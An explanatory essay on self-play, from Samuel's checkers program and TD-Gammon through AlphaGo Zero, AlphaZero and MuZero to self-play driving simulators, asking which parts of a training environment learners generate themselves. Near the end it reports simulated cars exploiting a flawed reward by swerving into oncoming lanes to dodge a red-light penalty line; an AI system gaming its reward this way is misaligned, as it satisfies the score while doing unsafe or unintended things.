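# Self-play and self-generated training tasks as a precedent for AI research that makes its own training environments

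## What does it mean for an AI system to make its own training data?

Machine learning programs learn a skill from examples or experience instead of following step-by-step instructions, and people have usually provided the examples. An exception is self-play, in which a program generates its own training data by playing games against a copy or an earlier version of itself. Researchers have used self-play on board games since the 1950s, and in recent years they have built systems that also generate their own exercises, opponents and practice worlds.

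Backgammon allows an unusually clean comparison of the two ways of learning because one researcher, Gerald Tesauro, built a program of each kind. Neurogammon learned from expert games and won the backgammon championship at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. Its successor, TD-Gammon, learned by playing both sides of its games, starting with random moves. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reported that after 200,000 such games, a version with no built-in knowledge of good play was about as strong as Neurogammon. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) described the same change in Go, where earlier versions of DeepMind's program AlphaGo had started from thousands of human games and the new version used none.

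### Learning from consequences

Neurogammon used supervised learning, in which a teacher supplies the right answer for every example. TD-Gammon used reinforcement learning, where the learner acts and its only feedback is a reward, a number that measures how well things went and often arrives long after the action responsible.

Suppose a program plays crosses in tic-tac-toe. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing a square. One complete game is an *episode*. The program gets a reward only at the end of the game, 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The *environment* is everything the program interacts with: the board, the rule that a filled square stays filled, the opponent's replies and the test for three in a row.

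Nobody tells this program which moves were good. It can work that out by keeping a table with one entry for each position, where the entry is its current estimate of the chance of winning from there, say 0.5 for every unfinished game at the start. It usually moves to the position with the highest entry and occasionally tries another at random. After a move it shifts the old position's entry a little towards the new one's:

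$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[V(s') - V(s)]$$

Here $V(s)$ is the entry for the old position, $V(s')$ is the entry for the new one, and $\alpha$ is a small number that sets how fast the entries change. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the entry for a position rated 0.5 that leads straight to a win (worth 1) rises to 0.55. The next time a game passes through the position before that one, the earlier position's entry rises too, by a smaller amount. Over many games, the effect of the win spreads back to the opening moves.

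The program has produced all of its own data here, since every position and result it learned from came from a game it played. The same is true of almost any reinforcement learner, including one that only plays against people. Systems differ much more in where their environments come from.

### The four parts of an environment

An environment needs tasks, such as playing from an opening position, proving a theorem or repairing faulty code. It needs rules that determine what happens after each action. A computer program that can apply those rules, and that researchers can reset and rerun at will, is a simulator. The environment also needs scoring, which turns an outcome into a reward, and a way to keep the difficulty matched to the learner. A beginner that loses every game to a champion gets the same reward whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from. Researchers call the order and difficulty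 of the tasks the *curriculum*.

*Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025), a survey of training environments for agents built on language models, divides the subject along similar lines, into task generation, task execution and feedback. Difficulty should be treated separately because a system can have endless tasks, sound rules and an accurate score and still make no progress if every task is far too hard. One of the three research questions in a later survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), is how agent and environment develop together in a closed loop.

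People or the learning system can supply any of these parts. If the tic-tac-toe program plays against a copy of itself, the copy supplies the replies and keeps the difficulty about right, because it improves whenever the learner does. People still supply the board, the rules and the test for a win. An environment is *endogenous* when its tasks, rules or scoring come from the learning system, so the tic-tac-toe environment is barely endogenous, even though no human plays in it.

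AI systems commonly generate only part of their training material. *EnvScaler* (2026) describes a method for producing practice environments in which language-model agents learn to use software tools. The method automatically builds working environments, writes several scenarios for each and generates functions that check whether the agent has left the environment in the right final state. However, it finds the themes for these environments by mining existing task sets, so saying that the system makes its own environments is fair but incomplete. To assess any such system, or a claim about one, readers need to know which parts it generates and which parts people supply. It also matters whether the learner itself generates the material, since a strong model writing exercises for a weaker one is closer to teaching than to self-play.

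The answer matters beyond games because people still supply much of the experience from which AI systems learn. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes three sources: internet text, demonstrations by paid experts, and training environments that require an AI to rebuild software people have already written. It gives the example of OpenAI, which has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for AI training. Some forecasts of very rapid progress assume that AI systems will take over AI research and surpass the best human researchers. Beyond that level, no human expert could demonstrate the work, so the systems would have to produce the training material themselves. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance group GovAI who was interviewed for Transformer's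 *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, doubts that money will remove the bottleneck within months.

### Samuel's checkers program

Self-play is nearly as old as the study of machine learning. By 1955, Arthur Samuel at IBM had a checkers program that learned. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that 8 or 10 hours of machine time were enough for a program to learn to play better than the person who wrote it.

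The program chose its moves by looking ahead, usually at least three moves, and scoring the positions it could reach on the assumption that each side would pick whatever suited it best. The score was a weighted sum of features of the board. In the more interesting of Samuel's two learning methods, the program adjusted the weights and swapped features in and out of the sum. (The other method simply stored positions and their scores, some 53,000 of them, and yielded what Samuel called a better-than-average novice.)

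At first he had the program learn while playing both sides, with little success. He then split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights fixed for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights, so the opponent grew stronger along with the learner. If Alpha lost, it received a black mark, and after three black marks the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, assuming that the search had got stuck. Apart from that crude reset, later self-play systems use much the same arrangement to match the difficulty to the learner's skill.

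Samuel's own choices shaped the scoring more than one might expect. Alpha compared its earlier score for a position with the score that looking ahead gave after the next moves, and changed the weights to narrow the gap, so it did not learn directly from winning. Samuel pointed out in a footnote that such a learner might settle on a quantity that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, which would always match its own later value but be useless for choosing a move. He prevented this by including a term for piece advantage that the program could not alter, which defined what it was supposed to learn. He noted that with the sign of that term reversed, the program would get better and better at give-away checkers, where the object is to lose one's pieces.

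Samuel also programmed the rules and drew up the list of 38 further features, of which the program used 16 at a time. He recognized the objection that the program should invent its own features, and replied that nobody had yet found a satisfactory way to make it do so. When learning went wrong, he could manually return the program to an earlier state. He also used human opponents and published "book" games, partly to train the program and partly to test it, but he refused to give it standard openings or tell it that the book moves were best.

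The results were modest. In a first series of 28 self-play games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and its play improved from extremely poor to what people who faced it described as better than average. The learning was erratic, and Samuel cautioned that he had not run enough games to show that it was stable. The program's reputation later somewhat exceeded its ability. IBM's *Research News* described one opponent, Robert Nealey, as a former Connecticut champion, but University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* dates his state title to 1966, four years after the game. In his follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel described an improved way of learning from book games and conceded that the program still could not outplay masters. By then, records of human games had become more important to the project, which is the opposite of what one would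 expect if self-play had been working well.

Samuel picked a game because it met his requirements for a suitable activity, which included a definite goal, at least one intermediate sign of progress towards it, and rules that are definite and known. He remarked that many economically important problems lack definite, known rules.

### TD-Gammon

Tesauro kept the idea of correcting an earlier estimate by a later one, but he replaced the weighted sum with a neural network and tied the learning to the actual result of the game. The network received a backgammon position and produced four numbers, its estimates for White or Black winning either an ordinary game or a "gammon", which counts double. After each roll of the dice it scored every legal move and played the one with the best expected outcome for the side to move. At each step the program then changed the network's weights $w$ by a rule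 that, for a single output $Y$, reads:

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

The first bracket is the same as in tic-tac-toe, the new estimate minus the old one. The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ shows how a change in each weight would alter the estimate made at step $k$, and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the latest difference corrects estimates from earlier in the game. At the end of the game the true result $z$ replaces the next estimate, so the last correction uses $z - Y_f$, where $Y_f$ is the final estimate. The learner receives the true result only at this point, and everything else it learns about good play has to be derived backward from that result.

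It is surprising that learning gets started at all, because two random players can take several thousand steps to finish a game that human players finish in 50 or 60. But within a few thousand games the network had learned basic tactics, such as hitting exposed enemy pieces and protecting its own, and after tens of thousands it had learned subtler ideas. The version that matched Neurogammon took as input only the number of pieces at each location. Neurogammon had both the expert games and hand-made features that encoded expert concepts, so self-play had made up for the lack of both.

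TD-Gammon overtook every earlier program only after Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made features to its input. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. Version 2.1, which had trained for longer and also looked a little way ahead before moving, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. TD-Gammon also changed how experts play. For about thirty years, nearly all of them had answered certain opening rolls with a risky play called slotting, and a program trained only to imitate expert records would have learned to do the same. After TD-Gammon's analysis rated a different move higher, slotting nearly disappeared from tournaments.

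TD-Gammon generated all of its training games but little of its environment. The program played against itself, so its own skill set the difficulty. People supplied the rules, the simulated board, the final score and, in the strong versions, the input features. After training, Tesauro also added a 1970s formula for deciding when to double the stakes.

Backgammon's dice also helped. Random rolls push players into positions they would not have chosen, so the learner sees a wide range of the game. The dice help bring every game to an end, even when the players move at random, and they make the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next, which is easier for a network to learn. Tesauro warned that in a game without chance, a self-playing program may explore only a narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. Researchers had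 already seen such failures in checkers and Go. Pollack and Blair, in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, give some reason to think that the setting accounts for a good part of Tesauro's success. They dropped his learning rule, started with every network weight at zero, and still produced a competitive player using simple hill-climbing, which keeps a changed network if it does better in play.

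Tesauro did not assume that the method would work outside games. A programmer can simulate a game's whole environment, which makes the supply of experience potentially unlimited. But a program learning to trade in a financial market may have only a fixed amount of historical data, and a robot has to discover how its motor commands translate into movement. He advised researchers to begin with problems where they could simulate most or all of the environment, such as planning a robot's path.

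## How did AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learn without human games?

Self-play had made little progress in Go, which, unlike backgammon, has no dice. The earlier programs NeuroGo and RLGO learned from self-play much as TD-Gammon did, but reached only a weak amateur level. AlphaGo Lee, the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Zero instead started from random moves. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues attributed its success to adding search to the training loop. The program searched ahead before every move of every practice game, and its neural network then learned to predict what the search would find.

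### The network and the search

The network's input $s$ consists of the current board position, the seven previous positions and whose turn it is. The network outputs a list of probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ for the 362 possible moves (361 points on the board and a pass) and a value $v$, which estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Training starts with random weights, so at first neither output is useful.

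No program can check every possible game of Go. A game may last 300 moves, with up to 361 choices at each. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* (2026), an interview with a researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo from scratch, estimates the number of possible games at around $361^{300}$. AlphaGo Zero uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which gradually builds a tree of possible continuations and mostly explores the promising ones. The name comes from older programs that judged a position by playing fast, partly random games from it to the end. AlphaGo Zero replaced those games with the network's estimate of the position's value.

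The search runs many simulations, each starting at the current position and following moves down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position once, producing a value and a probability for each possible next move. The program then goes back up the path and updates the running average value of each move, reversing the value's sign at every step because a good position for one player is equally bad for the other.

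On the way down, the program picks the move with the highest $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$, where

$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $a$ is a legal move from position $s$, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have already taken it. $Q(s,a)$ is the average value those simulations returned. $P(s,a)$ is the move's prior, the probability the network gave it before any search. The sum under the square root is the total number of visits to all legal moves $b$ from $s$, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is a constant that sets how widely the search explores.

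$U$ is a bonus for moves that the network rates as probable but the search has rarely visited. Each visit to a move adds one to the denominator, while the square root in the numerator grows more slowly. The bonus therefore shrinks for a frequently visited move, and the search's choice depends increasingly on the move's average result, $Q$.

### An example with three moves

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 1. An untried move has no average yet, so the programmer has to choose a starting value for $Q$, as Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* points out. AlphaGo Zero uses 0. For simplicity, assume that every simulation through A returns 0.1, every one through B returns 0.5 and every one through C returns −0.2. B is then the best move, although the network's priors favor A.

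On the first simulation, all three moves score zero, and the tie can go to A because it has the highest prior. On the second, A scores $0.1 + 0.6 \times 1/2 = 0.4$, against 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C, so the search chooses A again. By the third, A's bonus has shrunk and B's has grown, so B leads 0.42 to 0.38 and the search chooses it. This raises B's $Q$ from 0 to 0.5, and the next five simulations also choose B.

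| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Share of visits after 2 simulations | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| After 10 | 30% | 70% | 0% |
| After 20 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| After 1,600 (approximate) | 4% | 96% | under 1% |

Move C's bonus keeps growing while the search visits the other moves, until the search tries C on the 33rd simulation. The result is poor, so the search rarely selects C afterwards. In a real search, the values would also change as the simulations went deeper, which is how the program can detect that an attractive move fails several turns later.

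### Training on the result of the search

When the simulations are over, the program converts the visit counts into a new set of probabilities:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

The "temperature" $\tau$ controls how strongly the program favors the most visited move. AlphaGo Zero set it to 1 for the first 30 moves of a practice game, so it chose moves in proportion to their visits. After that it used a temperature close to zero, so it always played the most visited move. It also mixed random noise into the priors at the current position, with a weight of 25%, so that the search might try any move. TD-Gammon got this kind of variety from backgammon's dice.

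The game continues until both sides pass, one side resigns or it reaches 722 moves, and the program applies the rules of Go, which its designers had given it, to find the winner. For every position in the game it stores three things: the position $s$, the search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the result $z$, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network to reduce a single number, the loss:

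$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared gap between the actual result and the network's prediction. The second term multiplies the search probability of each move by the logarithm of the network's probability for it and adds up the products (written with $\top$). With the minus sign in front, it is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The last term penalizes large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorize its training positions. Here $\theta$ is the set of all the network's weights, and $c$ is a small constant unrelated to $c_{\text{puct}}$.

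In the three-move example after 20 simulations, the second term is 1.03, because the network gave the moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the search gave them 0.25, 0.75 and 0. The term would fall to 0.56 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. If the network had predicted a value of 0.1 and the player won, the first term would be $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Each training step changes the weights slightly to reduce both terms over a batch of 2,048 positions drawn from the latest 500,000 games.

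The next games began with a better network, so the same amount of search found better moves, which became the new targets. Every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far and took over generating practice games if it won more than 55% of them. Samuel's Alpha and Beta had a similar arrangement.

### Why the final result is not enough

A game of Go produces one result after a few hundred moves, and that result gives little idea of which moves were responsible. Jang tried a version of the loop in which the program still chose its moves by search, but the network learned only to copy the moves from games it had won. Its win rate stalled at about 50% against KataGo, an open-source Go program. His explanation was that if two evenly matched players play 100 games of 300 moves, perhaps one game is decided by a move that was really better, and the other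 wins are luck. A network that copies the winners then has only one useful move to learn from among some 30,000.

Search avoids this by giving the network a target at every position, including positions from lost games. The target is a probability for each move, which is more informative than a single number because it shows which alternatives were worth considering. Samuel had used lookahead to correct his program's scores for positions, while AlphaGo Zero used it to correct the choice of moves.

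However, nothing guarantees that the search will improve on the network. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang first described the search's output as a strictly better move at every turn, but when questioned he agreed that this was a rule of thumb. He explained that the search depends on the value estimates, and if those are wrong it can make good move probabilities worse. The estimates are wrong at the start of training, so the network first has to learn who wins from positions near the end of a game. It can learn this even from bad play, and the search then carries the knowledge back towards the opening. As in TD-Gammon, the final result is the only part of the training data that does not come from the network's own estimates. AlphaGo Zero played 10% of its practice games to the end, with resignation disabled, to check that it was not resigning games it could have won. Jang also recommends this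 because a program that always resigns early may lose its ability to evaluate late positions.

### The two AlphaGo Zero runs

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted about three days. The program played 4.9 million games against itself, using 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. After three hours it was greedily capturing stones like a human beginner, and by 19 hours its play reflected influence and territory. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use and later preferred variations that were previously unknown. It was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that are among the first things human players learn.

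AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. When training ended, the two programs played 100 games under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, and AlphaGo Zero won all of them. It ran on four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

That score overstates what the program gained by learning without human games, because it also had a better network. To measure the network's effect, Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same fixed set of self-play games. Changing the type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Merging AlphaGo Lee's two separate networks into one added about another 600 points.

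They also ran a fairer comparison by training a network of the same design to predict moves in a database of human games. This network played better at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. The human-trained network's greater accuracy at predicting human moves did not make it the better player. It matched 54.3% of professionals' moves, against 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days. According to the paper's text, the human-trained network was also better at predicting who would win professional games, but the paper's table lists a larger error for that network, 0.207 against 0.177.

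Self-play beat imitation in this experiment, but the human-trained network did no self-play afterwards, so the result does not show that human games are useless as a starting point. AlphaGo Master is a closer test of that, because it used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. It beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. For a second run, DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero a network with twice as many layers in its main part and trained it for about 40 days, over 29 million games. This version reached an Elo rating of 5,185, against 4,858 for Master and 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee, and beat Master by 89 games to 11. Master also used hand-made features and the older fast playouts, so the match does not isolate the effect of the human games, but it does show that a program trained without them could become stronger than the best program that had used them.

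The search still mattered after training. When the 40-day network played its most probable move without looking ahead, its rating dropped to 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015.

Learning without human games also took a great deal of computing. *AutoGo*, Jang's slides on his rebuild, lists 464,000 chip-hours for AlphaGo Zero and 40,000 for AlphaGo Lee. These figures are rough because the chips differed, but they suggest that DeepMind replaced a modest collection of human games with a very large amount of computation. The computation required has since fallen. The same slides list 12,000 hours for KataGo, which also learned from scratch, in 2020.

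### AlphaZero

In December 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Their program, AlphaZero, used the same loop with only a few changes. It predicts the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess and shogi games can end in draws. AlphaGo Zero had rotated and reflected its Go positions to get eight times as much training data. AlphaZero did not, because a rotated chess position is not equivalent to the original. It also dropped the 400-game trials and always used the latest network to produce games. It ran 800 simulations to choose each move in a practice game.

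A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full account in *Science* as *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. They reported that AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after 4 hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo after 2. Training was this fast because 5,000 TPUs generated games at once while another 16 trained the network. A single TPU would have needed more than two years to generate the chess games played in those 4 hours. Complete training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. The fully trained Go program won 61% of its games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

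DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights. It used the same learning algorithm and nearly all the same settings for chess as for Go, but the skill learned in one game did not transfer to another. For example, AlphaZero's chess network could not play shogi, and training it did not help the shogi network learn.

AlphaZero also searched differently from its opponents. It examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 60 million. Stockfish used alpha-beta search, which assumes the best play by both sides, so a single misjudged position can determine the score of a whole line. AlphaZero used Monte Carlo tree search, which averages over many positions. The 2017 paper suggested that this averaging lets a neural network's errors partly cancel out.

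### The dispute over the Stockfish match

The 2017 paper reported that AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. Chess programmers objected to the match conditions. Both programs had exactly one minute for each move, whereas most competitions give each player a total time for the game, as a critic quoted in The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) noted. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, criticized the fixed time in a statement to Chess.com, which a forum user reposted (Pineta, in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*). He said his team had put a lot of work into making Stockfish recognize critical moments and spend longer on them, and that the time limit made this work useless. He also complained that the version used was a year old and ran with far more parallel search threads than anyone had properly tested.

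Another complaint was that DeepMind had allowed Stockfish only one gigabyte for its hash table, which stores positions the program has already analyzed so that it need not analyze them again. A contributor to the forum thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong* calculated that at 70 million positions a second, Stockfish would overwrite about 700 megabytes every second, which would make the table almost useless over a one-minute search. Another participant asked whether anyone had measured an advantage from a larger table, and how much AlphaZero would gain from an opening book and freedom to manage its own time.

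The *Science* paper dealt with most of this. It reported a new 1,000-game match, with three hours a side and 15 extra seconds for each move. Stockfish used the same settings as when it won the 2016 computer championship, which according to the Chessprogramming wiki included 44 threads, a 32-gigabyte hash table and a database of solved endgames. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. It also won by a large margin in further matches against a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and a variant with a strong opening book.

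The critics were probably right that the first match overstated AlphaZero's advantage. Counting a draw as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match and about 57% in the second, so its lead fell from roughly 100 Elo points to 50. The critics had less reason to suspect that fair conditions would reverse the result. The hardware still differed, because Stockfish ran on ordinary processors and AlphaZero used TPUs as well. Stockfish could not have used TPUs, so a match on identical hardware was impossible. But chess programs had already been stronger than the best human players for years, so even a tied match against Stockfish would have shown that self-play from random moves could produce superhuman chess.

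## What did a perfect simulator with fixed rules replace?

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but Silver and colleagues still gave it some human knowledge of Go. They listed this knowledge so that readers could see what they would have to replace to train the program on a different game. They supplied the exact rules, which let the program find the legal moves in any position, work out the position that follows each move and determine who has won. They matched the network's input to the 19 × 19 grid of the board. They also used the game's symmetries. Rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value, and neither does swapping the colors, apart from the points White receives for moving second.

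The remaining item on the list is a scoring rule. Human players usually stop a game of Go once they agree who controls each area, and they remove stones that both accept could not escape capture. A program that plays at random may stop in a position where nobody could agree on this, and human scoring is then not well defined. Silver and colleagues therefore used Tromp-Taylor scoring in training, which treats every stone on the board as alive. Each player gets a point for each of their stones and for each empty point that connects only to their stones. A computer can apply this rule to any position without judgment. If Black has surrounded a corner that contains one hopeless white stone, human players would give Black the whole corner. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the empty points around the white stone count for neither side, so Black has to capture it to get the whole corner. DeepMind scored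 its test matches under Chinese rules, so the program trained on a slightly different game from the one it was tested on.

The list contains no advice about good play. Every earlier program had a rule against filling in one's own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive, but AlphaGo Zero had to learn not to do this. The list covers only knowledge of Go, so it leaves out other choices the researchers made. They borrowed the network's design from image recognition and tuned the search settings with a network from a preliminary run.

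### What the rules made unnecessary

Once the rules were in a program, DeepMind had a perfect simulator of Go. An early skeptical essay, *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018), placed Go in the simplest category of AI problems because, among other things, it is deterministic, fully observable and easy to score, and simulating it takes little compute. Each of these properties replaced human data or human judgment that DeepMind would otherwise have needed.

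A record of expert games shows which moves experts choose and what happens afterwards. In Go, the rules determine what happens after a move, so the program didn't need records to learn this. It applied the rules constantly as it searched ahead. At 1,600 simulations a move, and assuming 200 moves a game, the program examined about 1.6 trillion positions in its searches during the three-day run, compared with just under a billion in actual play. If the simulator had got one move in a hundred wrong, about 40% of 50-move continuations would have contained a mistake.

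A game record also leaves out the moves the player decided against, so a student who wants to know whether another move would have been better has to ask a teacher. AlphaGo Zero could return to the same position and try the other move any number of times, with nothing else changed. Nobody can do this with a patient's treatment or a product launch.

Both Go players see the whole board, so the program never had to guess at hidden facts, which people usually do by drawing on experience of similar situations. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), the poker researcher Noam Brown remarked that most strategic interactions in the real world involve hidden information. Self-play can still work in such cases, though the program must either search differently or not search at all. Libratus, a poker program that Brown built with Tuomas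 Sandholm, beat four professionals in January 2017 and finished $1.7 million ahead after 20 days. Later that year, a self-taught OpenAI program beat top players in one-on-one games of Dota 2, a video game in which players see only part of the map.

The rules also replaced a judge. Nobody had to decide whether AlphaGo Zero had played well, because the rules determined the winner of every finished game. Occasional random mistakes in judging would have been tolerable. If a judge had named the wrong winner in a random 10% of games, the program would have needed about 56% more games to detect that one move wins slightly more often than another. Consistent mistakes do more damage, because further practice only makes the learner better at getting rewards it should not receive.

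Finally, the games were quick to play. At 0.4 seconds a move, a 200-move game takes 80 seconds, and 4.9 million of them played one after another would take about 12 years. DeepMind finished in about three days, so it must have had about 1,500 games running at once. At the two hours a side allowed in the Lee Sedol match, the same number of games could take about 2,200 years. A system learns little from any single game of self-play, so the method was practical in Go only because each additional game took so little time and computation.

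### MuZero

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) described MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which searches without the rules. AlphaZero's search had used the rules to work out the position after each move, exclude illegal moves and recognize finished games. MuZero has a neural network that learns to do all three.

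The network first converts recent observations, such as board positions or images from a video game, into a list of numbers $s^0$, which researchers call a hidden state. It then looks ahead with two learned functions:

$$r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible move $a^k$, and predicts the immediate reward $r^k$ and the next hidden state $s^k$. From that state, $f$ predicts move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position. The search builds its tree entirely from these hidden states.

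To train the network, the program takes a position from a game it has played and feeds in the five moves that followed. It then adjusts the network so that, at each step, the predicted reward matches the real one, the predicted value matches how the game turned out, and the move probabilities match those of the search. The hidden states don't have to resemble a board. The network also learns not to suggest illegal moves, since they never occur in the games it trains on.

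MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. In Go, its learned model worked as well as a perfect one, even when the researchers let it search for 10 seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training. Nearly two years earlier, the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio had told Quanta Magazine that a learned model differs hugely from a perfect one, especially when the reality is complex. That difference seems to have persisted in Atari video games. MuZero set a new record across 57 of them, but extra search improved its play only slightly and stopped helping at about 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there.

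Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote that MuZero had no knowledge of the game rules, which is true of its search beyond the current position. The real rules still ran every game it learned from. After each actual move, the real environment produced the next position and the legal moves, and at the end it produced the result. In board games, MuZero ran 800 simulations for each actual move, so the learned model replaced most of the simulator's work, but not the practice games or their scores.

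MuZero also needed a great deal of practice. The main version used 20 billion frames for each Atari game, which is more than ten years of play at the normal 60 frames a second. Another version needed less new play because it searched its old games again with the latest network. It still used 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play, and its median score was 731% of the human level, against 2,041% for the main version.

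### Driving in simulation

A car on a real road cannot be reset to the moment before a crash, and each attempt takes as long as the journey. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are skeptical of forecasts of sudden AI progress, use self-driving cars to argue that real-world practice is slow. According to Transformer, their case study found that the technology developed along a path similar to AlphaZero's self-play but took decades instead of hours, because safety and practical constraints slowed each round of learning.

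Researchers have since moved nearly all of the training into simulation. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy in a simulator called Gigaflow, without any human driving data. Up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians share a map, each trying to reach its own destination, and one neural network controls them all. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, in under 10 days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. At the stated rate of less than $5 per million km, the run costs less than $8,000.

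The policy then beat specialist systems on three established driving benchmarks, two of which use scenarios from recorded traffic. On one of those two, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged that five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others were due to the benchmark, which sometimes started the car in a collision or swerved another vehicle into it. In long simulated drives, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents.

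Gigaflow lacks several of the properties that helped AlphaGo Zero. Its simulated drivers cannot see one another's destinations or driving styles, and the simulator adds noise by design. The policy also does no search, so it never uses the simulator to go back and compare alternatives. With enough simulated practice, neither full information nor this kind of branching was essential.

A fixed scoring rule was harder to do without. The rules of Go define a win, but nothing comparable defines good driving, so people had to write a definition. Gigaflow rewards a driver for reaching its destination, avoiding collisions and keeping to its lane, and penalizes running red lights, ignoring stop signs and moving abruptly. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this a minimalistic reward. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms in it and consider this kind of design laborious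 and brittle (*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, 2026). The benchmarks also define good driving differently. One penalizes running a red light almost as heavily as a collision, while another does not score red lights.

### Faults in the simulator and the score

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) applied the Gigaflow approach to a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to eventually use the policy in a real car. On one benchmark their two models scored 30 and 29 out of 100, against 93 for Gigaflow. The gap does not show that Gigaflow's result was wrong, because their networks were about a tenth of the size and trained on 630 and 57 years of driving instead of 9,500. The model that scored 29 hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did.

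Some failures came from the simulated physics. In early experiments the cars took sharp curves at speeds that no real car could manage, so the researchers had to add a limit on tire friction. They also had to vary how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration. Without that variation, the policies made no meaningful progress in another simulator with more complex dynamics.

Other failures came from the score. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering an intersection and penalized a car for crossing it. Some cars learned to avoid the line by swinging into the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers examined. Most of the rest arose because the benchmark and the training simulator defined a violation differently. The cars also drove through stop signs, because the map did not distinguish them from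 yield signs and the reward did not require a stop. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign cases the researchers reviewed, there was nobody to yield to, but in 14% the car created a dangerous situation.

In Go, a move that wins under the rules is good, however strange it looks. But a driving maneuver may earn a high reward only because of a mistake in the simulator or the score, and someone who knows how people drive has to notice the mistake.

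Cornelisse and colleagues tried to supply that knowledge with a small amount of human data instead of more reward terms. Their reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. A policy trained on this reward alone might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, since the reward penalizes neither. So they trained a separate policy to imitate 30 minutes of recorded human driving, then penalized the self-play policy for departing from what the imitator would do.

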